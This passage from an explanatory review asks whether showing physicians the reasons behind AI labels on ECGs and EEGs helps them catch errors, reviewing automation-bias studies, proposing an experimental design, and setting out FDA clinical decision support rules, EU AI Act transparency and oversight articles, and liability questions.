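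The imbalance between opinions and accuracy extends beyond ECGs and EEGs. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, judged only eight of its studies (15.7%) to have a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for trust and ease of understanding. In another, 118 non-experts rated counterfactual explanations above two kinds of heatmap for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The five clinicians Beck and John consulted about ECGs preferred the heatmap to the counterfactual, so non-experts' preferences may not carry over to physicians.

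### Reasons and accuracy

Cardiologists in one ECG experiment became more accurate after learning which features a model used. Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues (2023), in *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model*, trained a program to detect a weakly pumping left ventricle from 178 ECG measurements. They used SHAP to find the measurements that most influenced its answers, then reduced these to six findings, including inverted T waves in certain leads, low QRS complexes and a long QT interval.

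Seven cardiologists judged 100 ECGs, half of them from patients with a weak ventricle. They then watched a video about the six findings and judged the same ECGs again in a different order. Their average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.9%. Nobody repeated the test without watching the video, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Practice probably doesn't account for all of it, because in another experiment practice with feedback did not help. *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* describes a network that estimates a person's age from the ECG. Three doctors saw pairs of ECGs from people of the same age. The network's estimate was more than eight years too high for one person in each pair and more than eight years too low for the other. The doctors had to pick the ECG with the higher estimate. Over 134 pairs, they did not do significantly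 better than chance. Their accuracy was 64.4% before any feedback and 45.5% afterwards.

The physicians evidently did not learn the network's criteria from knowing the right answers, whereas Katsushika and colleagues told their cardiologists what to look for. But the tasks were different, and an ECG's apparent age may not depend on features that a person could learn to see.

The video experiment shows that physicians can learn from a model, much as the EEG trainees became more accurate with the six IFCN criteria. It doesn't show that reasons help physicians catch a model's mistakes, because the cardiologists never saw the program's label for any ECG.

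*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* directly compared AI labels with and without heatmaps on brain scans. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 scans in three steps. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a SmoothGrad heatmap. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but the heatmap's further gain, about seven of the 875 readings, was not significant. The neurosurgeons saw the prediction first, so the heatmap may have had little chance to change their minds. These averages also combine right and wrong predictions, so the heatmap might have helped with one kind and done harm with the other.

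An experiment with X-rays did separate them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants gave their own answer first and then saw the AI's feedback, which included a heatmap and a yes-or-no decision:

| | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |

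Because the participants had already committed to an answer, the drop shows that some gave up a correct reading after seeing the AI's wrong one. This is stronger evidence of automation bias than the ECG experiments provide, since a physician who sees the label from the start may just look less carefully. The heatmaps did not prevent the drop, but the figures cover all the feedback together, so we can't tell from them whether the participants would have done better or worse with the yes-or-no decision alone.

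*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested explanations only with correct advice, which its researchers acknowledge as a limitation. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes people more willing to agree with the program will improve their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful information in it.

### A test of reasons on right and wrong labels

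None of the ECG experiments described above compared wrong labels with and without reasons, so they don't show whether reasons help physicians catch errors. To test this, researchers would need to show physicians right and wrong labels, each with and without reasons, and assign these combinations at random. Another group would read the ECGs with no label.

The researchers would then have to report the results for right and wrong labels separately. Suppose that physicians review 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong, and that without reasons they accept 88% of the right labels and 42% of the wrong ones, much like the trainees from outside cardiology in Brno. Adding reasons could have very different effects:

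| Hypothetical effect of the reasons | Right labels rejected, of 900 | Wrong labels accepted, of 100 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons given | 108 | 42 | 150 |
| Physicians get better at telling right labels from wrong ones | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Physicians trust every label more | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Physicians doubt every label more | 225 | 20 | 245 |

Physicians make the fewest errors when they trust every label more, but they then catch only 40 of the 100 wrong labels, compared with 58 when they are given no reasons. This would look like the best result in a study that reported only average accuracy. Whether it is better for patients depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but it would not support the argument that physicians need reasons to catch mistakes.

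Such an experiment would need about 250 readings of wrongly labelled ECGs shown with reasons and another 250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong labels from 42% to 30%. If one label in ten is wrong, that requires 5,000 readings in total, and more in practice because one physician's readings tend to resemble each other. Novotny and colleagues obtained 1,500 readings, each with a single wrong suggestion, from only 30 physicians by making half of the suggestions wrong. This reduces the number of readings needed, but so many errors may make physicians more suspicious than they would be at work.

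The experiments should use wrong labels that a real program has produced, with the program's own reasons for them, because reasons invented by researchers may be too easy to reject. Physicians might easily reject a wrong label when its reason is visibly false. When the reason is true of the tracing but misleading, as with the moving leg in Sweden, they might accept the label more readily than if it came with no reason. Averaging the results could hide a benefit in the first case and a danger in the second.

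A classifier can also give a correct label with a wrong explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, published in 2026, describes a test in which clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases, first without AI, then with the AI's suggested dose, and finally with both the dose and an explanation. The researchers had scrambled the explanations so that they attributed the dose to the wrong factors, and the clinicians did not know this. The researchers combined dose accuracy and clinician confidence into one score. For ECGs, it would be better to score them separately, because the most worrying result would be a physician becoming more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

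Researchers should also ask which treatment each physician would choose, as the 2009 experiment did.

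## What US and EU rules require physicians to be shown

Researchers have not yet shown whether seeing the reasons for a classifier's label helps physicians catch wrong labels on ECGs. The United States and the European Union already have rules about what users of medical software should be able to understand, but neither set clearly requires a classifier to name the signal features that led to its diagnosis.

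### The US test for software that escapes regulation

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose a disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made an exception for some software that supports clinical decisions, now in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must meet all four of these conditions:

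1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as ECG electrodes and their electronics.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support a health professional, or make recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
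4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition resembles the argument for interpretable outputs, but the first excludes any program that reads an ECG. The FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) how it applies the conditions. This guidance is not binding, but the exclusion of signals is in the statute.

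Suppose a classifier reads a ten-second ECG and prints "atrial fibrillation: irregular beats, no P waves found". It also marks the relevant places on the tracing and describes its training data and accuracy.

| Condition | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No analysis of signals | No | An ECG waveform is a pattern, and detecting an arrhythmia in it counts as analysis |
| 2. Medical information | No | The FDA treats the waveform as a pattern, not as medical information |
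| 3. Recommendations | No | "Atrial fibrillation" is a specific diagnosis |
| 4. Independent review | Possibly | The physician can compare the reasons with the tracing |

In its guidance, the FDA gives software that detects atrial fibrillation as an example of a device. It lists only the first three conditions as failed, and tells readers to assume that an example meets any condition it does not mention. The FDA therefore counts this software as a device even though the physician can review the basis for the diagnosis.

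Software with a more cautious output would still be a device. FDA also counts a program as a device if it looks at five successive RR intervals, reports a possible irregularity and recommends further testing, because the agency considers five intervals in a row a pattern.

The result can differ if a person has already read the ECG. A professional's note that a patient shows signs of atrial fibrillation counts as medical information. A program that used this diagnosis to rank treatment options could avoid regulation if it also let the physician review the basis for the ranking.

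Urgent decisions are an exception. If a program uses ST-segment changes from a written ECG report to identify a possible heart attack, the FDA considers the program a device even though it never analyses the waveform. The agency thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases when they must act quickly.

The guidance has no EEG example, but the same reasoning applies. An EEG machine measures voltage continuously through electrodes, so a program that looks for seizures or epileptiform discharges analyses a signal. A seizure alarm in intensive care would probably also fail the fourth condition, because staff have to respond quickly.

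### What the FDA means by the basis for a recommendation

Under the fourth condition, the FDA mostly recommends giving professionals general information about the program, including its purpose and inputs, how it works in broad terms, what data its developers used, and how it performed in clinical studies. London wants similar evidence, but he would also demand trials comparing the program with usual care.

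The FDA also recommends that the output include relevant information about the patient, such as whether any input was missing or corrupted. In one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth condition, partly because the professional cannot find out which variables most influenced the suggestions. For atrial fibrillation, those variables would presumably include the P waves and the spacing of the beats. But the FDA makes these recommendations for developers who want their software to avoid regulation, and ECG and EEG classifiers cannot avoid it.

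### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. It reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction and still listed it as final in September. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had accused the agency of imposing conditions in 2022 that the statute did not clearly support.

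*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions. In 2022, the FDA treated a program that gave a single answer instead of a list of options as a device. It no longer intends to enforce its device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The FDA also deleted a statement that software giving a risk score for a disease fails the third condition.

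ECG classifiers still fail the first condition, so these changes do not help them. FDA staff said in a presentation that the update did not fundamentally change how the agency understands that condition. The new leniency in the guidance also explicitly excludes software that establishes a definitive diagnosis from waveform data.

The revision may reduce what physicians learn about software that can fall outside regulation. The FDA now accepts a summary of the software's general approach, in as much detail as suits the intended user, and warns against overloading users with information. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or proprietary algorithms to welcome this change. They also question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

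On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products. A company can now offer a watch that estimates heart rate variability without FDA review if the watch is only for wellness and meets several other requirements. The watch may suggest that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it would lose this exemption if it described the reading as abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, because they would be told to seek advice but not why.

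### What products on the US market show

The FDA's guidance covers which software counts as a device, but not what a device must show the physician. Manufacturers often obtain clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so they may be able to compare a program that gives no reasons for its output with an older one that also gives none.

The public clearance documents for the EEG program autoSCORE, which Innolitics has copied, show what the FDA accepted in one case. The company submitted a comparison of the program's results with expert readings as performance evidence, and the conditions of use require the physician to review the EEG independently. The program explains its results only through markers, which do not name the features of a wave. The FDA cleared it even though nearly half of its markers for focal epileptiform activity were wrong.

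US hospitals also use ECG software that gives no reasons for some diagnoses. For example, printouts from GE's 12SL program don't explain a label of atrial fibrillation. A company can therefore sell a classifier in the United States without naming the features behind each label, although two products are too few to establish everything the FDA asks of manufacturers.

### Three articles of the EU AI Act

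The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems. An ECG or EEG classifier is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before it goes on sale. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the deployer will usually be a hospital or clinic.

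| Article | Who has the duty | Who receives the information | What they must be able to do or learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | The people assigned to oversee the system | Understand its limits, interpret its output and override it |
| 86 | Deployer | The person affected by a decision | Learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision |

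The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to make the operation of a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for this purpose. They must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, and the foreseeable risks to health. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups of patients only "when appropriate".

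### Does "interpret the output" mean seeing the features?

If a program prints "atrial fibrillation, 97%", a narrow reading of Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires only that the instructions tell the physician what the 97% means, how often the program is wrong and which recordings it handles badly. A broader reading also requires that the physician be able to see that the program found no P waves.

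The wording of Article 13 favours the narrow reading, because "where applicable" would make little sense if every provider had to explain each output. The article also lists information that explains an output separately from information that helps a deployer interpret it, which suggests that the two are different.

The broader reading also has some support. The instructions must cover any technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A provider that has such a tool might therefore have to offer it. But this does not require a provider to build one, and a heatmap might count as a tool even if it gives no information about P waves.

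Technical standards may determine what physicians are shown in practice, because a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the Act. These standards are late, and EU lawmakers cited the delay as one reason for amending the Act.

### Oversight by a physician

Article 14 also requires the people who oversee a system to be able to stop it, disregard its output, and remain aware of automation bias. It's uncertain how much being aware of the bias would help, and the experiment in Brno did not test a warning about it.

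The Brno results suggest that a trainee's review can add more errors than it removes, contrary to the article's assumption that human oversight reduces risk. The Act does not require a second reader for medical diagnoses, but it does require at least two competent people to confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, except in areas such as policing and border control. A similar rule for atrial fibrillation would resemble the check that Lindow and colleagues proposed before a patient starts an anticoagulant.

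### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision significantly affects them, but only for systems listed in Annex III, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. Medical devices fall under Annex I, so a patient who took anticoagulants because of a misread ECG would normally have no right to an explanation under this article. Annex III does include emergency triage systems, so a program that used ECGs to decide which patients to see first might be covered.

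Even then, the hospital would have to explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation would not have to include the features of the signal, and it would go to the patient after the decision, too late to help the physician catch an error.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. AlgoSoc takes this to refer mainly to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions generally cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they are unlikely to apply when a physician reads the ECG before prescribing.

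### When the EU rules start to apply

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, the amendment moved the application date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For systems in Annex III, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

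Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. In the original Act, this period lasts until a system's design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using, after August 2028, an older classifier that never had to meet Article 13.

The duties themselves could also change, because the amendment lets the Commission limit parts of the AI Act where medical device law already gives equal protection. Lawmakers considered moving medical devices to Section B of Annex I, which would have applied the Act's requirements through medical device law instead of directly, but the final text left them in Section A. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, complains in its statement *AI omnibus* (2026) that device makers still face overlapping duties despite a Commission proposal from December to fix the problem.

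Adopting such a proposal might change little about what physicians see. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess medical devices, argues in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that a move to Section B would have transferred the same requirements into the rules for these devices.

### Who is liable for a wrong decision

These rules don't settle who must compensate a patient who is harmed when a physician follows or overrides an unexplained result. The fourth US condition concerns what a manufacturer intends its software to do, not when a physician's reliance on it becomes negligent. Article 14 requires that physicians be able to override an output, but it doesn't specify when they should or protect them if they are wrong. Courts would decide such cases under malpractice and product liability law.

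Suppose a physician accepts a false "atrial fibrillation" label and prescribes an anticoagulant, and the patient has a major bleed. The patient could argue that the physician should have looked for P waves. The physician could reply that the program gave no reason for its diagnosis, and the manufacturer could point to its instructions to review every recording. A printed reason might weaken the physician's position. If the report included "no P waves found" and the waves were visible in lead V1, the physician would have more trouble excusing the missed error.

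Suppose the physician rejects a correct label and the patient has a stroke. The patient could cite the program's accuracy, which Article 13 would require the provider to state. The physician could answer that average accuracy is weak evidence about one ECG, and that the label came with no explanation to weigh against their own reading.

A court could not fault a physician for misreading an ECG if the finding, such as a weak ventricle, is one that nobody can see on the tracing. It would more likely ask whether the physician should have ordered an ultrasound scan.
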